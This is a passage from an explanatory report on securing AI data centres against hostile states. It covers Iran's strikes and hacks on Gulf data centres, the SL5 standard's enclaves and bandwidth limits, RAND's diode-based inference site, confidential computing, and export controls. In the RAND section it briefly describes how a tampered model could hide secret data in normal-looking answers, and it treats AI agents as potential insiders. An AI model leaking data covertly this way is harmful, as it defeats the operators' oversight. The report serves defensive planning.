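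Hackers mostly had a supporting role. American and Israeli operations reportedly disrupted Iranian command and sensor networks just before the first air strikes, and Israel also broke into a popular Iranian prayer app. Iran and sympathetic hacktivists threatened and claimed many attacks in return, but long internet blackouts inside Iran limited what they could do.

They did cause serious trouble outside the region. On 11 March an attack disrupted Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and a group called Handala claimed responsibility. It presents itself as hacktivist, but security companies link it to Iran's intelligence ministry. The attackers apparently sent erase commands to Stryker's computers and phones through the system that manages them, much as the Viasat attackers had sent commands to modems. Many of Stryker's thousands of employees in Ireland, a neutral country, were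 unable to work.

Groups linked to Iran also attack industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. In November 2023 CyberAv3ngers, which the United States ties to the IRGC, broke into dozens of controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. Many still had their default password or none at all. The group chose them because they were Israeli-made, so the victims included American water utilities and a small Irish water scheme, whose customers lost water for two days. In April 2026 American agencies warned of new attacks on controllers from the American company Rockwell Automation.

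Data centres use similar controllers for cooling and power. An intruder who could stop the cooling pumps might put a data centre out of service for a few hours, compared with months for a drone strike. Such an attack could also reach countries that Iran would not dare to bomb. Changing the default passwords and taking the controllers off the public internet would prevent the simplest of these attacks.

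The United States sanctioned six officials of the IRGC's cyber command in February 2024 over the Unitronics attacks. In March 2026 the European Union sanctioned an Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, over operations that included hacking advertising screens during the Paris Olympics. Such sanctions can make it harder for the people named to travel or use foreign banks, but they evidently did not end the attacks on controllers.

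### Why Iran hit the data centres

The IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Amazon is one of four companies sharing a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Responsible Statecraft reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, so AWS was processing targeting data as well as serving Gulf banks.

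But "the same cloud" means the same company, whose data centres are spread across the world, so it does not show that the damaged buildings in the UAE and Bahrain were used for military work. The American military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that a data centre may hold military and commercial data at the same time, and that no one can tell from the outside what kind it holds.

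Under the law of war, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians. A data centre used to choose bombing targets might meet the first test, even if it also ran a bank's app. Amazon's contracts elsewhere would not be enough to meet that test.

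Others see the sites as symbols of the Gulf's alliance with Washington. The Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei to obtain American chips, a condition Responsible Statecraft calls a loyalty test. G42 was later one of only two non-American firms on a list of Iran's targets. Reddie thought Iran identified Amazon with the United States.

A third explanation is economic pressure. Iran was also hitting its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist sites, and a cheap drone can ruin expensive equipment. Rezaei has been open about this aim. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as predicting the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and losses for every American family. Threatening investors weakens Iran's claim that it chose the sites for their military use.

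Tehran has also presented the strikes as retaliation for attacks on Iranian civilian sites. It justified the July missiles by citing both Amazon's work for American military intelligence and an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

The explanations are compatible, and economic pressure fits the widest range of Iran's targets and threats. But they have different implications for a country that hosts data centres. If military use is the reason, keeping foreign military work out of the country might help, provided the attacker believes the host has done so. If the reason is American ownership or economic value, a host can do little short of turning the investment away.

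### Effects on investment

The Gulf states had hoped to become the third centre of AI after the United States and China. Responsible Statecraft reports that Donald Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, some of them for AI. Separately, Microsoft committed to investing $15.2 billion in the UAE, and Amazon promised $5.3 billion for data centres in Saudi Arabia.

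The war has made such projects harder to insure. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitating to go ahead and that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA thought little could be done to protect data centres, which are essentially huge warehouses, against bombs and drones. Operators will probably pass on at least part of the cost of premiums to their customers.

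So far, the published evidence suggests changed plans more than a withdrawal. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE was revising its AI data centre plan in September because of the attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that the options included building underground, which Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated could take three to five times as long. The Gulf states still have the money and remain committed to AI. Amazon can also afford to rebuild two regions, since it plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Persuading the customers who left to return may be harder while Iran is threatening to strike again.

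## 2025–2026: Designs for data centres that can resist a hostile state

Iran's drones put data centres out of service, but most designs for high-security AI data centres aim mainly to protect secrets, above all the model weights. Two ambitious designs appeared in 2026, both aiming at SL5, the security level that should stop attacks by the most capable states. The SL5 standard describes a closed network in which a company could train and use its best models. RAND's secure inference data centre would only run a finished model.

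### The network and its enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft, written by a non-profit task force with help from security staff at the leading AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself, at which point the company may gain more from using the model internally than from selling it. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. A company that had prepared them could then move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

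The standard has five parts: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. The network has an air gap, meaning nothing connects it to the internet or any other outside system, but it can still join several sites, including offices in another city. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. But the cables between sites run through places the company doesn't control, and the task force is unsure whether these links can withstand a state even with both devices.

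Inside this network, the weights stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each is in a single building and contains only the systems that have to read the weights, such as those that train the model or answer questions with it. Nobody can write and run code interactively there, and every program must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it runs. Elsewhere on the network, researchers and AI agents can try out unreviewed code in confined environments.

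This separation would have helped against attacks like the one on Axios. A malicious package might ruin an experiment, but it would not run next to the weights, and the air gap would stop it from contacting its controllers. The signature does not help, though, if the company unknowingly signs malicious code, as happened with Orion.

### How a bandwidth limit slows a thief

The standard also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. It sets no specific limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long the company thinks a theft could go unnoticed.

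Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them out would take about 93 days if outgoing traffic were limited to one megabit per second, but about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. The lower limit would give defenders much more time to notice.

One megabit per second allows nearly 11 gigabytes a day, or well over a billion words of text. That should be plenty for a company's own researchers, but a chatbot with 100 million daily users could send each of them only about 18 words a day. A company can stretch the allowance by sending out only the model's final answers and keeping its reasoning inside the enclave.

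The 93 days assume that the thief gets the whole connection. If legitimate traffic takes up nine-tenths of it, the theft takes about two and a half years. With the whole connection, a thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs only 23 days. If five enclaves hold the same model, each could leak a different fifth, which would take less than 19 days even without compression. A company should therefore set one limit for all its enclaves combined.

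The limit is attractive because it works even if nobody detects the intruder. But the task force acknowledges that it depends on the model being much larger than any data that legitimately has to leave.

### Buildings, chips, people and supplies

The standard's rules for buildings borrow from those that American intelligence agencies follow for rooms where they keep secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and people enter through a small lobby whose two doors never open at the same time. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which an attacker could otherwise read from outside. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which cuts those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The company's security chief can certify all this,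 but the task force admits that self-certification may not provide much assurance.

The accelerators have to protect the model even when an attacker controls the server around them. Each chip should decrypt data only inside itself, deny the server access to its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist being physically opened. Commercial chips do not yet do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate its memory. Chip makers also generally do not design for physical attacks.

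Signed code does not fully solve the problem either, because an attacker who controls the server might run approved operations in an order that leaks data. The chip could check the order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, or the company could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. Security features have to be designed into a chip before manufacturing, so a company that waits until it needs them will be years too late.

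Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights. The vetting imitates an American security clearance, including the disclosure form, but a private company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain. These checks might expose a North Korean worker using a false name, but they are less likely to identify a genuine engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The task force says companies may need the government's help.

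The supply chain rules cover data as well as hardware. The company must inspect components for tampering, test a sample of its accelerators and look for alternative suppliers where it can. All data a model might process, including code and images, must stay in a separate area until software has screened it for poisoning and other attacks. People then review what the software flags. The task force acknowledges that the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It therefore wants companies to record which version of the software screened which data, so that they can check old data again when detection improves, although a model may already have been trained on that data by then.

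### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility that avoids some of these problems because it only does inference, which means running finished models, and its software stays fixed. The design divides the facility into strictly separate compartments connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. The rules for exchanges between compartments are formally verified, which means that a computer has checked a mathematical proof that they meet their specification.

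Corland's emergency service, for example, might send a question to such a site's outer compartment, which would pass it inwards through a diode. The diode might have a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other, so nothing could come back through it. Another compartment would check the question's format and pass it to the model. The answer would leave through a second diode after a further check.

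An attacker who took over the outer compartment could send harmful questions but could not log in to the machine that holds the weights and explore it. The outgoing diode is the weak point because it has to let answers out. Formal verification can help ensure that the diode releases only answers in the right format. But a tampered model could hide pieces of secret data in answers that look normal, so the site would still need to limit how much data it sends out.

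In a design exercise, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) set out to protect an AI data centre from a state. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of attacks, and removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. The resulting design is a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking and very few people present. Its users have to put up with delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see limited promise in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

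RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software also means that operators cannot quickly repair a newly discovered flaw, though attackers will find the flaw harder to reach. Each new model has to come in from outside, and the diodes will protect it even if someone has already planted a backdoor in it.

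RAND says that a data centre able to resist a hostile state could be built today with proven technologies, and it recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. Having proven parts is encouraging but doesn't show that a complete site would work, because compartments that are secure separately can still fail where they connect.

### Can anyone prove the software correct?

Testing a program shows how it behaves on the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Until recently, proofs took so much expert labour that hardly anyone wrote them for large programs. RAND's design keeps the proofs manageable by giving the critical parts very few features. Another approach is to have AI write the proofs.

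Galois' *High Voltage* describes a trial that RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded. The software company Galois and its partner, Math, Inc., are trying to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of code that set up a connection in Linux's built-in version of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. The two companies use different proof tools on the same code. They plan to publish either a proof or a detailed account of what prevented one, and have not announced which.

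A second project, Keystone, deals directly with AI infrastructure. It aims to build software that runs language models and has computer-checked proofs of its key properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) justifies this work by warning that attackers could shut down a service, or that one customer could see the data of another sharing the same GPU. Britain's research funding agency ARIA funds the project on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If an AI system proposes a faulty proof, the checker will reject it.

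Keystone has only recently begun, so it is evidence of what researchers hope to do. Even a successful proof would leave gaps, because the specification might omit something important, such as an attacker who measures the chip's power use, and the hardware might not behave as assumed in the proof. WireGuard's 1,200 lines of code are also a tiny part of Linux, which has tens of millions.

### Confidential computing step by step

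The SL5 standard and RAND's design both call for special buildings, whereas confidential computing is meant for ordinary data centres, including ones whose operators the customer does not trust. Anthropic's stated reasons to use it are to protect model weights and to prove that users' data stays private.

Suppose a Belmark AI company wants to run its model in a Corland data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a process that would work roughly like this:

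1. The company encrypts the weights and stores them in Corland. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The data centre starts a small program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and of the software that started it. It signs this fingerprint, along with a new public key for the program. The signed record is called an attestation.
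4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, locked so that only this program can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and loads the model.
6. A customer can check the attestation too, then send a question that only the program can read. The answer comes back encrypted.

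The protection must also cover the accelerators. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own trusted execution environment. A company can also attach an ordinary accelerator to the protected part of the main processor, but data then travels between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not fully secure.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. To judge its safety, the AI company, the data centre operator and ideally the customers should examine the source code. Each should also compile the code and check that the results match, much as SolarWinds now does, because attestation alone would not reveal that someone had altered the program during the build.

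### What confidential computing leaves exposed

The easiest way to steal the weights may be to target the key that decrypts them. If the key service runs in an ordinary cloud account, a hacker who takes over an administrator's login can change the access rules to let himself decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a model has to load. For SL4 and SL5, the key should stay inside the trusted execution environment, which removes that danger but is difficult to engineer.

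If the company replaces a flawed program but forgets to withdraw the old version's access to the key, an attacker can start that version, pass the attestation check without forging anything and then exploit the flaw. The company may also have left unencrypted copies of the weights on the servers where it trained the model, or in a backup.

The hardware can have flaws of its own. An attacker may learn secrets by measuring how a chip uses its memory, or by cooling memory chips so that they keep their contents long enough to read. These physical attacks are a particular concern in a foreign country, whose government can order the operator to let government technicians in. The customer also has to trust the hardware's maker. If Arvenia obtained the maker's signing keys, by hacking or by legal order, it could forge attestations that looked genuine in Belmark and Corland.

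Some experts therefore want stronger hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, looks for ways to protect weights in sensitive national security settings where trusted execution environments (TEEs) are not secure enough. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers using TEEs to monitor AI without exposing users' data, but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Those assumptions are probably acceptable for a company worried about a dishonest technician or another customer, but they are much harder to justify against a state with physical access to the chips.

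Confidential computing is the closest of these designs to everyday use. A survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, found that 75% of organisations were adopting it, with 18% using it in production and 57% still running pilots, according to VentureBeat. The figures cover all kinds of computing, so they do not show how many companies protect AI models this way.

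### Threats and remedies in NIST's draft

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, covers a wider range of AI data centres. Many of them serve large numbers of customers over the internet and could never be air-gapped. These are some of the threats it describes and the remedies it suggests.

| Threat | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Someone collects a model's answers to train an imitation | Log requests and answers; have AI check requests first |
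| Other customers | One customer reads data that another left in a GPU's memory | Monitor how jobs behave; use confidential computing |
| Altered firmware | Malicious start-up code survives a new disk | Have a tamper-proof chip check software before it runs |
| Insiders and stolen logins | An administrator copies the weights | Zero trust; human approval for critical actions |
| Silent data corruption | A defective chip gets sums wrong without reporting an error | Screen chips; repeat calculations |
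| Failed servers | One machine stops during a long training run | Recompute only the lost part |

Silent data corruption is usually accidental, but to the operator it could look much like the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from rival states. Repeating some calculations on a different chip could catch both. But if all the chips have the same altered firmware, they may all give the same wrong answer.

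Some of the remedies conflict. If only the protected program can read a customer's question, the AI gateway cannot check it for signs of distillation. The company could run the check inside the protected environment, but that would add to the code everyone has to examine there. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because the agents act on their own and have access to internal systems. That makes human approval more important, but also more tiresome if the agents ask for it hundreds of times a day.

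The draft is a useful checklist, but it doesn't rank the threats or specify how strong each defence should be. A company could therefore follow all of it and still not know whether its defences would stop a state.

### Gaps in existing standards

A company can have both an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report without anyone testing whether it could withstand an attack by an intelligence service. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages its security risks, and a SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion of a service company's controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that sites for training the most advanced models are a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place that the likely attackers include capable states and skilled insiders.

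The SL5 standard shows more precisely where the gaps are, because the task force wrote it as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. For example, the standard extends the catalogue's rule against malicious code to cover poisoned training data. The catalogue has no direct equivalent of the standard's detailed construction rules. Even the intelligence agencies' rules needed tightening in places. They require physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, whereas the standard requires them for all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves the protected area.

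Guo and Tomlinson point out that a traditional audit describes a system on a single day, but an AI data centre's models and data change constantly. They recommend automatically recording every access to the data, although doing this without slowing the computers is difficult.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Attacker it should stop | Cost to research | Readiness in late 2026 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
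| SL5 standard | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | High: tested code only near the weights, and perhaps no training across several sites | First draft; aims for 2028 or 2029 | Expert judgement; known gaps in chips and data screening |
| RAND's inference site | The most advanced states | Low for training done elsewhere; unsuitable for experiments | RAND says work can start now | Proven parts, but no published test of a whole site |
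| Confidential computing | Hackers who control the server, and dishonest operators | Moderate: every change to the protected program needs checking | On sale from major cloud companies | Working products, with known weaknesses |
| NIST's draft | Many kinds, with no promised level | Low to moderate | Many of the measures are available | Mostly established practice, untested as a set |

The designs can be combined. The SL5 standard already uses ideas from confidential computing for its accelerators. A company could also train a model on an SL5 network and run it for a ministry at a site like RAND's. If it sold the same model through an ordinary cloud, a thief would target that copy instead. The SL5 network has no public services, so a company that wants to sell its best model must either accept weaker protection for one copy or sell a less capable model.

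### Objections and replies

The most obvious practical problem with the SL5 standard is training across several sites. If two sites trained a one-terabyte model together and had to exchange updates as large as the model, each exchange would take 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, and 10,000 exchanges would take about two and a half years. Developers can reduce the size and number of exchanges, but perhaps not by enough. The task force suggests carrying updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day, but calls this speculative and asks for better ideas.

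A company could avoid the problem and stay within the bandwidth limit by training everything in one building. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would find such a concentrated target easy to sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centres gives attackers a chance to intercept the traffic between them.

Every design is vulnerable to insiders, because people have to write and approve the code and repair the machines. The SL5 task force relies on pairs of people and on limits that no single employee can lift. This makes betrayal harder, but two employees can collude, or one can fail to watch the other closely. The task force is unsure how to vet foreign staff to the same standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring it wants. A developer in a third country might find vetting even harder, because the standard relies heavily on American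 rules.

Many researchers will dislike losing the freedom to run code next to the weights. The task force replies that the strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves, and that companies can prepare for them now without applying them yet. This is a reasonable compromise, but the work it slows would include some safety research, because studying a model's internal workings requires access to the weights. The preparations also cost money even if the company never uses them. Comer and Young report that agreeing on strategy early can save time, in one comparison cutting two months to two days, but this saving applies to planning a data centre, not to doing research in one.

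No one has published a full-scale test of either SL5 design. The task force calls its draft a first version and invites companies to report their results from trying it. RAND wants prototypes, which hired attackers could test for mistakes. It would be somewhat reassuring if they failed to break in. But no company can hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate the attacker described in the standard, so confidence in SL5 will always rest partly on judgement.

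### Secrecy without continued service

The SL5 standard lists availability among its aims, along with secrecy and protection from tampering, but most measures in its first draft are about theft and tampering. Some could make interruptions more likely, such as the encryption devices between sites, which are meant to block all traffic when they fail. The task force has not settled how to provide spares for these devices, or how to keep a power or cooling fault in one protected area from affecting another.

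RAND's summary claims secrecy and protection from tampering but not continued service, which makes emergency response a slightly surprising recommendation. An isolated site could be valuable if a cyberattack had disabled the internet, provided the site had its own electricity and a dedicated line to the emergency service. It would be much less useful if users had to wait for answers, as they would in Comer and Young's design.

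Confidential computing does almost nothing to keep a service running. Its key service adds a point of failure, because a program that restarts while the key service is unreachable cannot decrypt the weights. If AWS's customers in Bahrain had used confidential computing, the strikes would have destroyed just as much of their data.

Recomputing lost work and adding spare hardware are the remedies in NIST's draft that do most to keep a service running, but they help mainly after ordinary faults inside a working data centre. Surviving the loss of a whole site requires a copy at another site.

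## 2025–2026: Defence spread across suppliers, sites and countries

A company that fears losing a data centre can keep a copy of its systems at a second site or rent from a second supplier, though a second system doesn't always make its owner safer. Governments have been considering similar precautions, such as using AI models from more than one country and defending AI infrastructure jointly.

### When a second system helps

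Suppose two systems each have a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year, and a failure in one has no effect on the other.

| Arrangement | What has to go wrong | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sites that can replace each other | Both fail, so the service stops | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weights stored at two sites | Either fails, so the weights leak | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.19 |
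| Traffic behind two encryption devices in a row | Both fail, so the traffic is exposed | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Two sites that share a component with a 0.05 probability of failing | The component fails, or both sites do | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | About 0.06 |

The second site makes an outage ten times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of theft. Using two encryption devices in a row instead of one, as in the SL5 standard, makes exposure ten times less likely, but the connection can fail if either device breaks.

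The shared component makes an outage about six times as likely as with fully separate sites. Adding a third site would reduce the probability only from 0.06 to 0.05, whereas halving the component's own failure rate would reduce it to about 0.035. Looking for what the existing sites share is therefore often better than building another.

The figure of 0.01 also assumes that failures are unrelated, but the strikes in the Gulf were related. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely for a hostile state. The calculation is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting outages.

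Encryption can reduce the conflict between continuity and secrecy. Corland's land registry could store an encrypted copy of its records in another country and keep the key at home. A thief would then need both the copy and the key. But the key must survive whatever destroys the original records, so the registry might keep a spare in an embassy. Encryption works less well for a model in use, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run it.

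### What different suppliers have in common

Two suppliers may depend on the same factory, program or government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point to the Taiwanese company TSMC's dominance of chip manufacture and the Dutch company ASML's lead in the machines that print advanced chips. Someone who buys accelerators from two designers may therefore still lose both supplies if one factory in Taiwan is disrupted.

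Using several kinds of chips and software helps against a flaw that only one kind has, but switching between them takes preparation. The New York Fed study found that NotPetya did less harm to customers with several possible suppliers, but changing shipping companies is probably much easier than rewriting software for another company's chips.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* draws on 21 experts' views and recommends that governments find out which data centre components come from China, then move that supply to more trusted countries. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) names some of these parts: printed circuit boards, cooling equipment and optical transceivers, which connect computers to fibre-optic cables. It adds that a small set of vendors supplies the controls for power, cooling and fire suppression.

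Mapping suppliers would be useful even without a dispute with China, since it could reveal dependencies that operators don't know they share. The full map would also help an attacker choose a target, so a government would have to limit who saw it. Moving supply out of China should make Chinese tampering or a Chinese export ban less dangerous. But if every buyer moves to the same few remaining manufacturers, a fault at one of them will affect more data centres.

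### The cost of duplicates and the case for one provider

A fully duplicated data centre needs a second set of power equipment, cooling and AI hardware. The American Security Project wants investment in AI computing by 2030 to exceed current projections by at least $500 billion, partly to provide spare capacity. Only about 1% of American data centre capacity is available to rent, and 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. A company that plans to rent elsewhere after an attack may therefore find nothing available.

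There is a good case for spending the money on one provider instead. A large provider can hire specialists that its customers could not afford, and the customers' staff have only one system to learn. Suppose the budget for two sites, each with a 0.1 probability of failure, could buy one site with a probability of 0.02. The single site would be twice as likely as the pair to suffer an outage but far less likely to leak the weights. If the pair shared the component from the earlier example, the single site would be less likely to suffer either an outage or a leak.

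One well-defended provider is thus usually better for protecting a secret, or for a customer who would struggle to run two systems well. Two providers are better for a service that must not stop, and the second need not be as good as the first. If the backup has a 0.3 probability of failing, the probability that both fail is only 0.03. A company can also keep its best model with one provider and a less valuable model with another, so that it has a backup without storing its most valuable weights in two places.

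Even an excellent provider has to obey its own government, though, and in June 2026 customers around the world lost access to two of the best American models as a result.

### How allies lost access to American models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

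According to Lawfare, the department cited a possible way around the limits on the models' hacking abilities. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that officials feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. The two explanations are compatible, but the order also cut off countries that were helping the United States defend against China and Russia.

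Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented. An earlier American rule would have controlled exports of some model weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 before its main obligations took effect. The new order covered access to a model running on a company's own computers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says it is unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

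Anthropic's customers all lost the models at the same time, whichever cloud company they used, because the legal order applied to Anthropic, not to the cloud companies. A bank in Corland that bought Fable through two clouds would have been no better protected than a bank that used one, and spare hardware would not have helped either.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, after an interruption of less than three weeks. By then the French president had warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

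Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, says European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. But a customer who switches entirely to a Chinese online service faces the same problem with a different government. China could also stop releasing its best future models.

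### Does a country need its own AI?

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey in Britain think most other countries cannot realistically compete in training such models. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a large training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

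They recommend that countries learn to run models themselves, which is much cheaper than training them. An essential service should have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different model-producing countries, and an open model as a fallback. The country should store the open model's weights at home, own enough accelerators to run it, and regularly practise switching over.

Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows what such a fallback involves. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary customers.

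Many projects described as national are less independent than they sound. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found a foreign partner in about 70% of the projects in its index, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A national cloud can keep data under local law while still depending on American chips. It also leaves everything exposed to an attack on that country, which proved damaging in the Gulf.

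Supporters of national AI can cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built partly because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis. American promises did not persuade Europe that the expense was unnecessary. Sceptics reply that the June order may have been an aberration and that people get around such controls anyway. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls.

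Woodward and Rogoyski answer that even a leaky control can do harm if it locks a country out for months. They also mention a June executive order that set up government review of the most advanced models before release, which makes further restrictions more likely. Open models do not fully remove the risk of losing access, since Washington was reported in July 2026 to be considering limits on access to Chinese ones. A country could still run weights it had already stored, but it might have trouble getting a newer version.

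On balance, a small country has good reason to be able to run a capable model for a few essential services, but little reason to try to train a leading one. Losing a coding assistant for 19 days is expensive but seldom dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think a poorer state would protect itself more by spending on the basic security of power, water and other essential services than by spending on training models.

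### What experts ranked highest

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda, was meant to establish which defences the whole field should work on first. Researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular interviewed five experts and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added and merged ideas and scored the importance of the resulting projects from 1 to 5.

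Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts on each one. To calculate a project's cost-effectiveness, they multiplied its average effort by one more than the number of existing efforts, then divided its average importance by the result. If five teams are already working on a project, its score is a sixth of what it would be if nobody were.

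The experts scored a national strategy to deter attacks on AI highest for importance, followed in order by sharing government threat intelligence with AI companies, rules for what AI agents may access, and confidential computing. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of security guidance, which the experts thought much less important but fairly easy.

The order at the top depends heavily on how the researchers converted the scores to points. They gave 100 points for a 5, 10 for a 4, 1 for a 3, 0 for a 2 and −10 for a 1, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. They based these values on the descriptions the experts saw beside each score, which is reasonable.

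Deterrence averaged 46.89 points and intelligence sharing 46.75. Deterrence's average is only possible with four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, which average 4.0 on the original scale. The published figures imply averages on that scale of about 4.3 for intelligence sharing and 4.4 for confidential computing, which nobody scored below 4. The experts disagreed about deterrence more than about the other leading projects, and it came first because a few of them supported it very strongly.

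The researchers recruited largely through their professional networks, and Irregular sells security tests and audits of the kind the agenda recommends. They disclosed this and had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking usefully summarises what a small group of well-informed people thought, but the differences between the top few projects are too small to mean much.

### Incident reporting and an information-sharing centre

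OpenAI did not tell the authorities about its 2023 break-in because it judged that the hacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. IAPS cites this decision as a reason for AI companies to report both incidents and near misses. A single company may have too little information to make that judgement. If three companies each noticed a failed login from the same hijacked router, only someone who saw all three reports would suspect a campaign.

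Most AI companies have no general duty to report cyberattacks. IAPS wants AI data centres covered by a pending American rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report them. The American Security Project wants the government to designate AI data centres as a separate critical sector, which would give one agency clear responsibility for them. It also wants a permanent law to protect companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats. The existing law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026.

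*AI Security Priorities* recommends a dedicated information-sharing centre for AI companies, similar to those in finance, energy and health care. When a member reported an attack, the centre's staff would remove confidential details and warn the other members. The centre would also pass on government warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already lets some leading companies coordinate, but it does not include every company and covers security in less depth than the proposed centre would.

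The sooner the centre sends a warning, the more companies it can help. If an attacker tries the same method on ten companies, one a day, a warning after the third attack can help seven of them, but a warning after the ninth can help only one. If the attacker hits all ten at once, as with an altered software package, the centre can help only with the recovery.

Companies may worry that a report will help a competitor, lead to a lawsuit or break competition law. The agenda suggests legal protection for honest reports and strict rules on who may see them. Members would also have to trust the centre's security, since a database of several companies' unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for spies. A centre limited to American companies might not warn a data centre in Corland.

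### South Korea's integrated framework

CSIS's *South Korea’s Integrated Cyber Defense Framework* is a proposal by Sunha Bae, a researcher at a South Korean security institute, and the government has not adopted it. Bae wants to combine active cyber defence with reactive response. Active cyber defence would find and disrupt attackers' systems, including some abroad. Reactive response would cover recovery after an attack and penalties such as sanctions and prosecutions.

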